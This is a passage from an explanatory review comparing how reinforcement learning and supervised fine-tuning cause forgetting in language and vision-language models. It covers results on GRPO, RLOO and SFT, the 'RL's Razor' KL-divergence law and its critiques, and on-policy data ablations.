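| Geometry3K | 37.7 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 16.8 |
| PathVQA | 21.8 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 41.3 | 40.5 | 33.3 |
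| Super-CLEVR | 41.1 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 54.2 | 55.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 49.5 | 61.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 53.9 |
| FM | – | – | −10.4 | −2.3 | −2.1 | −3.8 |

RLOO and ReMax are RL algorithms that differ from GRPO mainly in what they compare each answer's reward with. RLOO uses the average reward of the other sampled answers, and ReMax uses the reward of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

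GRPO finished six points ahead of SFT in sequence, and close to SFT on all the data at once. (Lai and colleagues print 62.9 as the average for the latter, but its seven scores average 61.5.)

Subtracting FM from the final average gives the average of each task's best score, which is 64.4% for SFT, 62.3% for GRPO, 61.7% for RLOO and 57.7% for ReMax. Each method had only one run, so the two-point difference between SFT and GRPO may be noise. SFT and GRPO reached about the same best scores, but SFT then lost eight points more than GRPO. ReMax forgot far less than SFT but ended with about the same final average because it had learned less.

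### General tests, with and without written reasoning

Lai and colleagues also tested the final models on three benchmarks outside the sequence. MMMU has college-level questions with images, MMLU-Pro is the ten-option exam from Hou and colleagues' experiments, and POPE checks whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. They ran each test twice, once asking for reasoning before the answer and once for the answer directly.

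| Test | Start | SFT | GRPO | RLOO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, reasoning | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 48.7 |
| MMMU, direct | 48.7 | 39.9 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 35.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct | 40.0 | 30.1 | 42.2 | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| POPE, reasoning | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| POPE, direct | 82.2 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 87.2 |

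The starting checkpoint scored higher when it reasoned before answering, by 3.4 points on MMMU and 7.5 on MMLU-Pro. After SFT, reasoning made almost no difference. The reference answers in these datasets are typically a letter, a number or a few words, so SFT may have taught the model to stop reasoning usefully. That would explain nearly all of the loss on POPE, where the drop shrinks from 5.2 points to 0.7 when the models answer directly. It can't explain why SFT still lowered direct-answer scores by 8.8 points on MMMU and 9.9 on MMLU-Pro.

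*SEFE* (2025), a study of forgetting in image-and-text models, distinguishes superficial forgetting, where the model answers in the wrong style, from essential forgetting, where the format is right but the content is wrong. Accuracy alone does not separate the two, so some of the remaining loss could be superficial.

SFT on all seven datasets at once also lowered the MMLU-Pro score with reasoning, to 33.2%, so training in sequence was not the main cause of the drop on that benchmark. RL did not always protect general ability either. With ReMax, the MMLU-Pro score fell 12.1 points with reasoning, although it rose a point with direct answers.

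### Why RL might forget less

Two possible explanations are the KL penalty and the written reasoning that the RL runs used. Lai and colleagues removed each in turn from GRPO. The final average was 59.5% without the penalty and 59.4% without the reasoning, compared with 60.0% for the full method. They concluded that neither is the main reason.

The first result needs some caution because training without the penalty became unstable on the last three tasks, and Lai and colleagues restarted it from earlier checkpoints until it converged. The resulting model also scored only 74.2% on POPE with reasoning, 12.4 points below the starting model. So the penalty may do little for the trained tasks but still matter for general ability.

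Their own explanation is that RL concentrates its updates on questions the model can already partly solve. They define the forgetting risk of an update $g$ as $\mathcal{R}(g) = g^{\top}Fg$, where $F$ is a matrix that gives more weight to parameters to which the answers on old tasks are sensitive. Under some technical assumptions, they show that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}(g_{\mathrm{RL}})\big] = \mathrm{Var}[r]\cdot\mathcal{R}(g_{\mathrm{SFT}}) + \text{error}$$

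If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and the reward is 1 or 0, the reward's variance is $p(1-p)$. The variance is zero when the model always or never answers correctly, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $p$ is one half. SFT has no such limit on its updates and trains on every example, whether or not the model could have found the answer.

The theorem fits RLOO better than GRPO. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the variance factor whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. GRPO still makes no update when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, yet the two methods led to about the same amount of forgetting.

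A bigger problem is that Lai and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for RL. By their definition, the risk grows with the square of the step size, so a step one tenth the size cuts the risk of one update by a factor of 100, while the variance factor guarantees only a factor of four. SFT also used batches of 24 examples, compared with 512 prompts for RL, so it probably made more updates. These runs can't separate the effect of the method from that of the step size. Other researchers explain the gap by how little RL moves the model from its starting checkpoint or, like Chen and colleagues, by on-policy data.

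Another experiment gives the account little support. Lai and colleagues filtered out questions for which none of the model's sampled answers earned a reward, expecting more stable training. Training took 44% less time, but the final average fell to 57.5% and FM worsened to −4.5.

### What the runs show about acquisition

Scores on the seven trained tasks measure only improvement on those tasks, so any evidence of generalisation has to come from the three general benchmarks. GRPO raised scores on these benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.3 points in a single run, which is too little to show a new ability.

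SFT's best result is on PathVQA, where it ended at 62.2% and GRPO at 41.3%. Only one task followed PathVQA, so SFT had little opportunity to forget it. Wording could explain part of the gap, since an answer must match the reference apart from capitals and spacing. On VizWiz, for example, GRPO rose from 51.8% to 63.8% when it trained without written reasoning. But the same change lowered its PathVQA score to 38.2%, so the reasoning format does not seem to have limited RL there. A likelier reason is that SFT supplies the correct answer, while RL must first produce it by chance. The filter discarded 57.5% of the PathVQA training questions because no answer to them was rewarded. That share is only a rough guide to the difficulty, because the filter also discarded more than half of TextVQA, where the starting checkpoint already scored 62.8%.

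*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* describes a similar trade-off with jigsaw puzzles, a task chosen because it was absent from pretraining data. Qwen2.5-VL models learned the puzzles quickly with SFT but forgot a great deal of their earlier knowledge. They kept that knowledge when trained with RL, though they learned the puzzles more slowly.

The instruction-tuned start and the reward also make the retention results harder to interpret. A tenth of GRPO's reward was for writing a marked block of reasoning followed by a boxed answer, and the reasoning versions of the tests specified the same format. RL therefore reinforced an instruction-following habit throughout all seven tasks, while SFT on short answers did not.

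### Newer tasks

Lai and colleagues' datasets were released two to seven years before the model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the model may have been pretrained on similar material, which would make the skills easier to retain. They built a sequence of five tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The figures are average accuracies for Qwen3-VL-4B, which started at about 35%.

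| Training | Just after each task | At the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | −22.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | −6.5 |
| GRPO without it | 59.3 | 48.5 | −10.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 55.3 | 44.7 | −10.6 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −14.1 |

RL caused much more forgetting than in the older sequence, though still less than SFT. Training with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, also led to more learning than SFT, so RL is not always slower. The average score on eleven general benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 44.9% after SFT and to between 50.9% and 53.1% after RL. Lai and colleagues had seen the average improve after GRPO. The model and training settings changed along with the tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that familiarity caused the difference.

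Luo and colleagues also suggest that the KL penalty helps unreliably because GRPO computes it on prompts from the current task, while forgetting is a change in behaviour on prompts from earlier tasks. Their alternative, which limits changes to the parameters that changed most during earlier tasks, raised GSPO's final average to 67.3%.

Other studies also find that RL only partly prevents forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that RL consistently beat SFT but still forgot appreciably. *Taming the Implicit* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that forgetting under RL rises sharply when successive tasks are very different.

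### Can learning a style destroy content?

SFT also teaches a model the wording of its examples. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* whether learning the wording alone can make a model give wrong answers on an old task. They studied a small linear classifier because they could calculate its updates exactly.

Every prompt is a vector $x$ with one of two correct answers, and each answer has $M$ wordings, much as "4" and "four" both answer 2 + 2. The rule for the correct answer is the same in every task. Tasks differ in their average prompt $\mu$ and in which wordings the teacher prefers. The teacher is always right. SFT imitates the teacher's wordings, while RL rewards any wording of the correct answer. The score of wording $a$ splits into two parts:

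$$\text{score}(a) = \langle \alpha_{c(a)},\, x\rangle + \langle \beta_a,\, x\rangle$$

All wordings of the same answer share the weights $\alpha_{c(a)}$, and $\beta_a$ is the model's preference for one wording. The model outputs the highest-scoring wording, so a strong enough preference can change which answer it gives.

For the same model and prompt, SFT and RL change the difference between the two answers' shared weights in the same direction, with RL taking the smaller step. They differ in the preferences. If the model starts with none, RL with exact averages never creates any. The average SFT step moves $\beta_a$, apart from a component along the direction that determines the correct answer, by

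$$\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\rho(a) - \frac{1}{M}\Big)\mu$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\rho(a)$ is how often the teacher uses wording $a$ when that answer is correct. A favoured wording thus becomes likelier on any prompt that resembles the new task's average, including prompts where the other answer is correct.

In one simulation, the model began with no errors on either of two tasks and then trained on the second. The teacher used one wording 99% of the time for one answer, and two wordings equally often for the other. After about 800 steps of SFT, errors peaked at about 13.4% on the old task and 19.4% on the new one. After a million steps, they had fallen to 1.25% and 1.81%. The model trained with RL made no errors at any point. Liang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that SFT causes errors, but this guarantee covers only the first three steps. They also prove that the errors eventually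 vanish if the step size is small enough.

In a longer simulation with eight tasks and updates averaged over very many prompts, the gap between the methods disappeared when the teacher used all wordings equally or when every task's average prompt was zero. With only 25 prompts per task, SFT still did worse.

The classifier gets the content of the answer wrong, not just the wording, which *SEFE* would class as essential forgetting. The errors later shrink even though the style preferences remain, because the shared weights grow strong enough to outweigh those preferences. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that training has erased the underlying rule.

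Some of the errors may also depend on how the model's answer is selected. Suppose the model gives 40% probability to the only likely wording of "yes" and 30% to each of two wordings of "no". If the single most likely wording is selected, the answer will be "yes", although "no" has 60% in total.

RL's perfect score depends on starting without style preferences and averaging over every possible answer. An instruction-tuned checkpoint has strong style preferences, and practical RL samples only a few answers per prompt. When Liang and colleagues used sampled answers, RL forgot more than it did when averaging over every answer, and the difference shrank as they took more samples. In Lai and colleagues' runs, the format reward also gave RL a style to learn, but that style was the same for all seven tasks, while the wording of the SFT answers could change with each dataset.

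## Distance from the starting model as a predictor of forgetting

Lai and colleagues' runs could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of its step size. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran each method many times with different settings and looked for one quantity that would predict forgetting in all the runs. They chose the KL divergence between the starting checkpoint and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. They argue that RL forgets less because it finds solutions close to the starting model, and that SFT could forget just as little if it were trained on the right example answers.

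### Trade-off curves on four tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, where the model has to call the right software function with the right arguments. They also trained OpenVLA-7B, a model that controls a simulated robot, to pick up a can. RL used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. SFT used the same prompts, with answers from stronger models (DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry).

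They measured retention in the language model as accuracy on six benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MMLU (exam questions), IFEval (following exact instructions, such as a word limit) and HumanEval (short programs). For the robot, they tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

Shenfeld and colleagues plotted each run's accuracy on the new task against its accuracy on earlier tasks. The runs with the best trade-offs form the Pareto frontier, where no other run does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. They kept the runs within two points of the frontier and fitted a smooth curve to them.

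As new-task accuracy rose, accuracy on the earlier tasks stayed almost flat under RL but fell under SFT. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the earlier ones. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Comparing frontiers is fairer than comparing single runs, because a method can't look good by barely training. The learning rates for the two methods also overlapped, and SFT had more chances to find a good trade-off, since the listed settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and only 10 for RL. The frontier still depends on the settings tried. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that SFT runs with similar gains can differ widely in forgetting.

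In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues call their starting checkpoint the base model, but it is instruction-tuned. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, compared the same Qwen model with its base checkpoint. Post-training had raised its IFEval score from 45.3% to 72.7% and its HumanEval score from 36.6% to 71.1%. When they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on new documents, the scores that post-training had raised most tended to fall most, with a correlation of 0.94 across seven tests. Some of the forgetting that the six benchmarks measured in *RL's Razor* may therefore be a return towards the base checkpoint's performance.

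### The claimed law

The proposed predictor is

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is the set of new-task prompts, $\pi_0$ the starting checkpoint and $\pi$ the trained model. To estimate it, one lets the starting checkpoint answer a new-task prompt, compares the probabilities that the two models give to that answer, and averages the log of their ratio over many answers and prompts. The order is the opposite of the one in RL's KL penalty. $D$ is therefore large when the trained model has almost ruled out answers that the starting checkpoint often gave.

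Shenfeld and colleagues claim that when forgetting is plotted against $D$, all runs fall on a single curve, whatever the method or settings. If so, SFT and RL differ only in how far along the curve they end up. Estimating $D$ requires no data from earlier tasks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a language model could do before fine-tuning.

For the language models, a quadratic curve fitted to the points accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.71$). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates and point out that the errors average zero. But the errors of any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so this average doesn't show whether the rest is noise or the effect of a missing cause. RL runs also tend to have lower KL and less forgetting than SFT runs, so any other difference between the methods could produce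 some of the correlation between KL and forgetting.

### The digit-parity experiment

To test the idea with many more runs, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network sees a digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. As in language tasks, many different answers can earn full reward.

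The researchers first trained a three-layer network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 pictures of clothing, giving each digit a random label of the right parity. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothing it lost.

A made-up example shows that equally accurate solutions can be at very different distances from the starting model. The table gives the probability of each label for a picture of a 6.

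| Network | Label 0 | Labels 2, 4, 6 and 8, each | Odd labels, each | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Trained, still spreads its answers | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| Trained, nearly always answers 0 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 2.01 |

Both trained networks are right 99% of the time, but one has moved fourteen times as far as the other.

SFT pushes the network towards whichever solution the labels contain. In one version, Shenfeld and colleagues labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, they used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any label of the right parity. They also calculated "oracle" labels, which give the smallest KL divergence from the starting network of any solution that is always right. To do this, they took the starting network's probabilities, removed the wrong labels and rescaled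 the rest. RL with a vanishingly small KL penalty ends at the same solution.

With about 500 runs per method, counting checkpoints saved during training, the quadratic fit reached an $R^2$ of 0.96. The two arbitrary labellings led to different trade-offs between digits and clothing, but their points lay on the same curve of forgetting against KL. SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than RL. Shenfeld and colleagues also used SFT to train a network on labels from an RL-trained network, and the two networks performed the same on both tasks to within the noise.

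These results are stronger evidence than the correlation because the experimenters deliberately changed the labels. Forgetting changed when they varied only the labels and kept SFT as the method, but not when they replaced RL with SFT on an RL-trained network's labels. In this task, then, forgetting depends on the distribution of answers that the network learns, and the choice between SFT and RL matters only because they usually learn from different answers. In Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiments, SFT similarly matched RL on generalisation when its answers came mostly from the RL-trained model.

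The digit task also let Shenfeld and colleagues compare KL with other possible predictors.

| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL, averaged over the starting model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL, averaged over the trained model's answers | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute change in probabilities) | 0.80 |
| Change in parameters, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

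The order of the two models in the KL divergence makes little difference here. Parameter changes predict forgetting poorly, which agrees with Joshi and colleagues' observation that neither parameter drift nor the loss on the new task predicted severe forgetting in language models. KL divergence is not among the signals they list.

### Does the oracle result carry over to language models?

The evidence for language models is mixed. When Chen and colleagues used SFT to train a model on answers generated during a GRPO run, it gained slightly less and forgot slightly more than with GRPO, which is close to the digit result.

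Another of their methods, Self-SFT, is harder to reconcile with it. Self-SFT trains on correct answers sampled from the starting checkpoint. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a model and discarding the wrong answers gives the distribution closest to that model among those that are always correct. Self-SFT data are therefore samples from a language-model version of the oracle, yet training on them still caused severe forgetting. On one task, the trained model had a KL of 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO.

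This is probably because a few samples represent the oracle poorly. There are only ten digit labels, so the labels of many similar pictures together show the whole distribution. A mathematics problem has a vast number of possible answers, and Chen and colleagues sampled only five per prompt. A model that fits those five closely can move far from the distribution that produced them, so training on low-KL data does not guarantee a low-KL model.

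### Why RL tends to stay close

RL differs from ordinary SFT in training on the model's own answers and in pushing down the probability of wrong ones. To separate these two features, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods on the chemistry questions. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and behaved like GRPO. The other, SimPO, learned from both right and wrong answers from outside sources and behaved like SFT. At the same new-task accuracy, the methods that used the model's own answers also had smaller KL.

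They explain this with a theorem for right-or-wrong rewards. Each RL update samples from the current model and shifts probability towards the correct samples, so it aims at a reweighted copy of the current model. Under certain conditions, repeating this leads to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\Pi}\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0]$$

where $P^*$ is the set of models that are always right and $\Pi$ is the set of models that the network can represent. Of all the perfect solutions available, RL would reach the one nearest to the start, even without a KL penalty. This preference gives *RL's Razor* its name.

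Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet one of the conditions, a restriction on the shape of $\Pi$. In their digit experiment, SFT on the oracle labels did better than RL, which suggests that RL in practice falls short of the ideal.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model made of two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old curve to zero, while RL barely changes an old curve that is already correct. Part of this difference comes from how the model is set up, because the RL target explicitly includes the old behaviour and the SFT data do not.

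### A new ability requires a larger move

A small KL from the starting model is not evidence that what a model learned carries over to new tasks. Chu and colleagues changed the rules of their card game at test time, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured new-task accuracy only on held-out questions of the kind used in training. Their results therefore do not show whether RL training on chemistry would help with any other new task.

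A calculation in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a study of self-distillation that takes the KL law as an assumption, helps to show how closeness and acquisition can conflict. Suppose the starting checkpoint answers a prompt correctly with probability $z$ and the trained model with probability $a$. The KL divergence between them splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{z\log\frac{z}{a}+(1-z)\log\frac{1-z}{1-a}}_{\text{needed for the new accuracy}}\;+\;\underbrace{z\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_0^+\|\pi^+]+(1-z)\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_0^-\|\pi^-]}_{\text{avoidable}}$$

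Here $\pi^+$ is the model's distribution over correct answers only, and $\pi^-$ is its distribution over wrong ones. In the digit example, both trained networks had to move 0.14 from the starting model. The network that nearly always answered 0 moved an avoidable 1.87 more by shifting probability among the correct labels.

RL can reduce the avoidable part of the KL divergence from the starting model, but no method can reduce the part needed to learn the task. Reaching 99% accuracy requires a divergence of at least 0.14 nats for a model that starts at 90%, 1.6 for one that starts at 50%, and 4.6 for one that starts at 0.1%. If forgetting follows KL divergence, a model can most safely learn tasks it can already nearly do. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL began to cause forgetting when the new target was further from the starting distribution.

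### Where the relation fails

Chen and colleagues also tested the law directly. Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and the average drop on other tasks was 0.52. A straight line would account for about 27% of the variation, much less than the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues got from a quadratic. The table shows the results for Chen and colleagues' two smaller models. Each cell gives the drop in percentage points, then the KL. SFT used answers from a larger Llama model. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

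| Model and trained task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

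GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as the law predicts. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL led to less forgetting in four of the six rows, though by only about a point in one of them. KL is also a poor guide to forgetting across tasks. Llama had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing, while Qwen had a KL of 3.0 after Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. Answer length may explain some of this, since a KL summed over a whole answer grows with the number of tokens. Pooling tasks with such different scales would also lower the overall correlation.

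Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the relation by fine-tuning two instruction-tuned models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, to learn from documents. They compared KL on the training data with drops in score on IFEval and a mathematics test. With invented news articles, all four correlations were positive, between 0.22 and 0.54. With biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. Each correlation was calculated from only six points and would need to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be distinguishable from chance, so these results neither confirm nor refute the law.

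Luo and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect exceptions. Their objection to GRPO's KL penalty, that it covers only prompts from the current task, applies to $D$ as well. They prove a bound that uses the KL on the old task instead:

$$|\text{change in average reward on the old task}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

$B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $D_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the average KL per token on the old model's answers to old-task prompts. KL on new-task prompts can replace $D_{\mathrm{old}}$ only if the old and new tasks are similar enough. That condition may hold better for chemistry questions and a general exam than for the varied image tasks on which Luo and colleagues observed forgetting after RL.

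The bound is loose for long answers. For a 1,000-token answer with a KL of only 0.001 per token, it still allows a loss of 71% of the reward range. It is also only an upper limit, so a model's answers to old prompts can differ greatly from the starting model's, for example in wording, and still be correct.

### Attention heads as an alternative measure

That possibility may explain a result in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, which trained the same starting checkpoint as Shenfeld and colleagues, also on chemistry questions. The RL model forgot less than the SFT model even though its KL divergence from the starting checkpoint was larger. The researchers suggest that the preservation of a model's circuits explains retention better than how close its outputs stay to the starting model's.

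They looked for circuits among the model's 576 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. They altered each chemistry question, for example by swapping its answer options, and recorded each head's activity on the altered version. Then they searched for a small set of heads whose recorded activity, when copied into a run on the original question, made the model give the altered question's answer.

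This circuit had 297 heads in the starting checkpoint, about 265 after SFT and about 296 after RL. The SFT model's circuit included 52% of the original heads, and the RL model's included 68%. Each circuit contains about half the network's heads, so random sets of the same sizes would include about 46% of the original heads for SFT and 51% for RL. RL's overlap is well above chance, and SFT's is only slightly above it.

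The experiment is an imperfect test of the KL law because the researchers measured KL on the retention benchmarks, while the law concerns KL on new-task prompts. They also trained the RL model starting from the SFT model, so its larger KL may reflect the second stage of training. If so, the higher overlap would mean that RL restored some of what SFT had disrupted, much as Jin and colleagues found for accuracy in the card game.

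The link from circuits to forgetting is also indirect, because the researchers identified the heads using chemistry questions, the task they trained the model on, but measured forgetting on other tasks. A model could keep its chemistry circuit and lose the heads it needs for writing code.

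## Gain and drop in Llama and Qwen models: the role of on-policy data

In the digit experiment, forgetting depended on which answers the network learned, whatever the training method. Chen and colleagues reached a related conclusion with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They argue that RL causes less forgetting because it uses on-policy data, meaning answers the model has just written. To test this, they removed or replaced parts of RL one at a time.

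### The comparison

All four starting models were instruction-tuned: Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each run trained one model on one task (IFEval, MMLU or Countdown), with 10,000 to 13,000 prompts. The drop is measured on five other tests: the two tasks not used for training, the mathematics test MATH, and two safety tests. WildJailbreak checks whether a model withstands attempts to trick it into harmful answers, and WildGuardTest checks whether it refuses harmful prompts.

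Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with two forms of supervised fine-tuning. SFT trained on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and Self-SFT trained on the starting checkpoint's own correct answers. GRPO sampled five answers per prompt and used a KL penalty of strength 0.05. Each run lasted two epochs.

The table shows the two larger models. Each cell gives the gain and then the drop, in percentage points. REINFORCE is an older, simpler RL algorithm that Chen and colleagues used in one of their ablations (experiments that remove part of a method to see whether it matters).

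| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |

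The average drop was about 25 points for SFT and half a point for GRPO. The widest gap came from training Llama on MMLU, where SFT gained 11.1 points and dropped 38.5, while GRPO gained 14.6 and had no drop. Joshi and colleagues later ran the same evaluation code and found that the starting checkpoint averaged 56.3% on those five tests. By that measure, SFT removed about two thirds of the model's accuracy on them.

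The gains are much less one-sided. SFT gained more than GRPO on IFEval with both models, and slightly more on MMLU with Qwen. GRPO's clearest lead is on Countdown, but that comparison is weak. Joshi and colleagues found that the SFT answers released for Countdown contain no written reasoning, although the prompt tells the model to think first. SFT therefore taught the models to give an equation without working it out, which could explain SFT's small gains on Countdown and some of its drop on MATH.

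Llama forgot more than Qwen on all three tasks, even though a Llama model wrote the SFT answers. If answers from an unfamiliar model caused the forgetting, Qwen should have forgotten more. This is another reason to doubt that explanation, but a weak one, because Qwen may just be more robust.

Chen and colleagues also tried Self-SFT at a tenth of the usual learning rate. The model forgot less but also learned less, even with ten epochs, and they concluded that SFT has to trade learning against forgetting. But in a later re-run, Joshi and colleagues found an SFT setting where Llama 8B gained 12.1 points on MMLU with no drop.

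### What the gain and the drop measure

The gain covers only the trained task, so transfer to a new domain could only appear in the other five tests. Some transfer might be expected, because Countdown and MATH both involve arithmetic. But when GRPO raised Llama's Countdown score by 60.4 points, the average on the other tests rose by only half a point. A five-point improvement on MATH alone would raise that average by one point, so the half-point rise neither shows transfer nor rules out a small amount.

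The tests used to measure the drop include IFEval and two safety tests, which measure behavior that largely comes from instruction tuning. These are three of the five tests when the trained task is MMLU or Countdown, and the safety tests are two of the five when it is IFEval. Chen and colleagues included the safety tests because fine-tuning often erodes safety behavior, which makes them sensitive to forgetting. Some of the 38.5-point drop may therefore be a loss of instruction-following and refusal behavior that a base checkpoint would mostly not have had, though the averages don't show how much.

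Results from AlpacaEval, a conversation test that measures how often a model's replies beat GPT-4's, support the same conclusion. Llama 8B started with a win rate of 41.6%. After SFT, its win rate was 23.5% if the training task was IFEval, 11.6% if it was MMLU, and zero if it was Countdown. After RL, it stayed between 41.2% and 43.1%. Qwen's win rate fell from 36.5% to 0.4% after SFT on Countdown. Two epochs of number puzzles probably made the models stop writing conversational replies, rather than erasing everything they knew about the topics in these conversations.

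### Forward and reverse KL

Under the usual view of their training objectives, RL should forget more than SFT. SFT minimizes the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}[\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$, and RL minimizes the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*]$. The two give the same result if the model $\pi_\theta$ can match the target $\pi^*$ exactly, but they favor different compromises if it can't. Suppose, in an invented example, that the target gives 49.5% probability to each of two good answers and 1% to a bad one, and that the model must be one of the two in this table.

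| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One third on each answer | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 98% on one good answer, 1% on each of the others | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the first model. It averages over the target's answers, so it heavily penalizes a model that puts almost no probability on a common one. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so it penalizes the first model for often giving the bad answer but hardly penalizes the second for putting little probability on a good one. A peak in a distribution is called a mode, so people describe forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking.

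The language models retained their old knowledge when trained with a mode-seeking method. If the old knowledge is one mode and the new task is another, such a method might be expected to move to the new mode and abandon the old one.

### The two-Gaussian simulation

Chen and colleagues tried to explain this with bell curves (Gaussians) on a number line. The target distribution has an old mode centered at −3 with three quarters of the probability, and a new mode centered at 3.5 with the rest. They measured retention as the share of the old mode that lies under the model's curve, and learning as the share of the new mode that does. The model trained on samples from the new mode in SFT and on its own samples in RL.

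In the first version, the model was a single bell curve that started near the old mode. When the gain reached 0.9, SFT had lost 0.64 of the old mode and RL had lost 0.70. Here SFT forgot less, as the usual view predicts, because it stretched the curve over both modes.

The second version gave the model two bell curves. One started near the old mode, and the other, with a quarter of the probability, started at 0.5 and had to reach 3.5. RL moved the second curve to the new mode and left the first largely intact. SFT stretched the second curve and then took probability from the first, losing 0.12 of the old mode at the same gain of 0.9. With a learning rate as low as RL's, SFT kept the old mode but failed to learn the new one in the 1,000 updates allowed. Chen and colleagues think that language models, which can do many different things, resemble the second version more than the first.

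The two-curve model starts with a great advantage because it already has a separate component of the right size for the new task, which only has to move three units. Under RL, forgetting began as that distance grew from four units to six.

The choice of target matters even more, as the formulas in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* show. Suppose the two modes don't overlap and the model already has both shapes right, so that it only has to learn how much probability $w$ to put on the old mode. SFT on new data alone minimizes

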